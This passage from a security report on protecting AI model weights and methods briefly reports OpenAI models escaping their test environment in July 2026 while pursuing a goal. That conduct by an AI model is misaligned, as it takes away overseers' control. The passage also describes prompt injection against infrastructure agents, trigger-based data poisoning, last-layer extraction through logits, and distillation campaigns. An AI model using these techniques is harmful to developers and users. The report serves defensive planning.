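Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied the same standard in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said the policy did not cover the critic's scenario, because a May 2025 amendment had excluded "sophisticated insiders".

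The critic and the employee then disagreed about who counts as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. The critic thought this definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included cloud providers, whereas readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100 at Anthropic. The employee had meant people with authorised access to the weights, at Anthropic or a partner, and doubted that thousands at partners had such access.

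On that narrower reading, Anthropic still promised to stop a provider's technician who has physical access to a server but no permission to read the weights. The employee believed that Anthropic met this promise, but did not know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls. The employee also promised to argue for clearer wording in the next version.

It is still unclear whether the technician could get the weights. A reply in Anthropic's defence pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to prevent its staff from accessing customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The review is useful evidence about Amazon, but it does not cover Google or Microsoft.

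The critic responded that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a list of safeguards that most data centres lacked. The attacks on confidential computing described earlier support the critic's general point, though nobody demonstrated them on Anthropic's servers. Neither side published enough about those servers to settle the dispute.

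B can avoid the argument over definitions if its contract states separately whether the promised protection covers the provider's administrators, technicians, executives and subcontractors. For each group, B should ask what would stop them and who has checked. Keeping the key service out of the provider's control and using confidential computing protect B from the administrators. B also needs an independent party to watch the racks to protect it from the technicians, because the provider's own logs are poor evidence against it.

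### Suppliers whose products arrive compromised

Isolation depends on the equipment and software inside the boundary being what B thinks they are. At the end of 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, warned that some test versions had installed a malicious package. An outsider had uploaded a package to a public store under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components, and the installation tool gave priority to the public one.

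The package collected small files and login keys from users' computers and sent them out disguised as DNS queries. It ignored large files, so it would not have taken a 1 TB model, but the keys it took might have given an attacker access to one.

Isolation would have helped here. If B's servers could look up only a short list of approved names, and the lookups never left the cluster, the package would have had nowhere to send the keys. It could still have damaged files or waited for a permitted connection.

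B can prevent this particular mistake by installing only from its own package store and fixing the exact version of each component. Checking the maker's signature is not always enough, because a signature can prove who released a program but not that the program is harmless. In 2024 a developer who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the XZ Utils project, which makes compression software for Linux, hid a back door in its official releases. An engineer at Microsoft noticed that logins had become slightly slower and found the back door before it had spread widely.

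Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts considered software supply chain attacks feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. The experts thought altered hardware was much harder for the two weakest classes, since it takes physical access or contacts in manufacturing. The proposed measures become stricter with each level:

- At the third level, the company audits outside software and opens copies of outside code in a separate environment.
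- At the fourth, it uses reproducible builds, so that independent parties can compile the same source code and compare the results. This reveals a change made during compilation, but not malicious code in the source. The company also has someone independent verify the hardware supply chain.
- At the fifth, different parts of the company buy through separate channels, so that one compromised supplier does not reach all of them.

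A tenant that rents two servers depends on the provider for most of the hardware measures. The tenant can ask which manufacturer supplied each component and whether anyone inspected it.

### AI agents with permission to be inside

Companies increasingly let AI agents write code, repair servers and run experiments. An agent that maintains B's cluster might need permission to read logs, restart servers and start programs. It would then have much of a human administrator's access and could use it on many machines within minutes.

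Such an agent can cause harm even if no password is stolen. An outsider may hide instructions in a document or error message that the agent reads. The agent may also pursue its assigned goal by a method nobody intended, as OpenAI's models did when they got out of their test environment in July 2026.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies see two other risks as growing concerns. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may reveal restricted parts to an employee who is not allowed to see them. An attacker could also plant text in a model's training data so that the model later collects or sends out secrets when it encounters a certain trigger.

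Isolation limits the damage if B keeps agents out of the weight enclave and behind the outbound cap. B also has to restrict what each agent may do:

- Each agent has its own account, so the logs show which agent acted and for whom.
- An agent that works for an employee can open only what that employee may open.
- No agent can read the weight files, change the cap or alter its own permissions.
- A person approves any action that moves weights.

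The last rule should not allow a second agent to stand in for the person. Two agents that run the same model may both accept a misleading instruction, so their approvals are not independent.

### Recovering part of a model from its answers

Customers normally receive a model's answers and learn nothing exact about its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), however, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the company's ordinary paid service for less than $20.

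To choose the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far, and W is the last layer, a table with one row for each token and d columns. If B's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and d is 16,000, each list of scores contains 100,000 numbers but is a weighted sum of the same 16,000 columns of W.

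Someone who collects more than 16,000 varied lists can therefore calculate how many independent columns they come from, which reveals d. The same calculation recovers W, but with its columns mixed in an unknown way. In this example, W contains 1.6 billion of the model's 500 billion parameters, or about 0.3%, and the method does not recover the layers beneath it.

The services did not show customers the scores for every token, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them using two options. One revealed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. They also found the hidden dimension, d, of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google restricted their services in response.

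The result matters mainly because it disproved the assumption that answers can never reveal exact weights. It did not give anyone a working copy of a model. Isolation would not have prevented it, since a paying customer could make every request involved. B has to limit the numerical detail its service returns with each answer.

### Imitating a model through distillation

A rival can get much of a model's value without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The resulting model may imitate the original well only on the kinds of task the rival asked about. AI companies routinely use the method on their own models to make cheaper versions.

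Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models without permission. Together they held more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
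| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, coordinating tools |

Besides copying finished answers, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer, and used Claude to score answers during reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

An outbound cap would hardly slow such a campaign. At 500 tokens each, the 16 million answers would total about 32 GB of plain text, roughly a thirtieth of the size of B's 1 TB model. Answers ten times longer would still total only about 320 GB. The cap also has to let them through, because they are ordinary answers to customers.

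Limits on each account would not catch it either, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. Resellers make these patterns harder to find. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

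Anthropic has since tightened identity checks on the types of account the laboratories abused most often, and it shares warning signs with other developers and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for customers. It gives no measurements of how well any of this works.

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence, in some cases with support from other companies. It did not publish the records that outsiders would need to check this. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three laboratories and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, which gives the general claim some support. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry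 practice begins.

The number of exchanges also does not show how much the rival models gained from them. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the laboratories' progress to such extraction, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to better algorithms. Both explanations can be true, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Knowledge that fits into a conversation

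Algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, are even harder to keep inside a boundary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rival can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Someone could have overheard the basic idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The potential gain is large, since better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

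Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, including six that are not in RAND's work on weights. Among the six are drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit some human weaknesses, such as carelessness with passwords and the risks from former employees. These ratings are the judgements of 20 experts and do not measure how often each kind of theft happens.

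Isolation still protects the source code, experiment results and design documents if B keeps them on restricted systems. The main recommendation for protecting what people remember is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their work requires. At the second level this is an informal habit. At the third, there are also written lists of who may know what, and at the fourth, each group's data is encrypted with a different key. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups, so an employee planted in one of them by a foreign state would learn only that group's secrets.

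Strict measures would slow research considerably because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts largely agreed that research would slow, but disagreed about when the protection was worth it. A company that expects attackers to go mainly after its weights could protect them at SL4 and its methods at only SL2.
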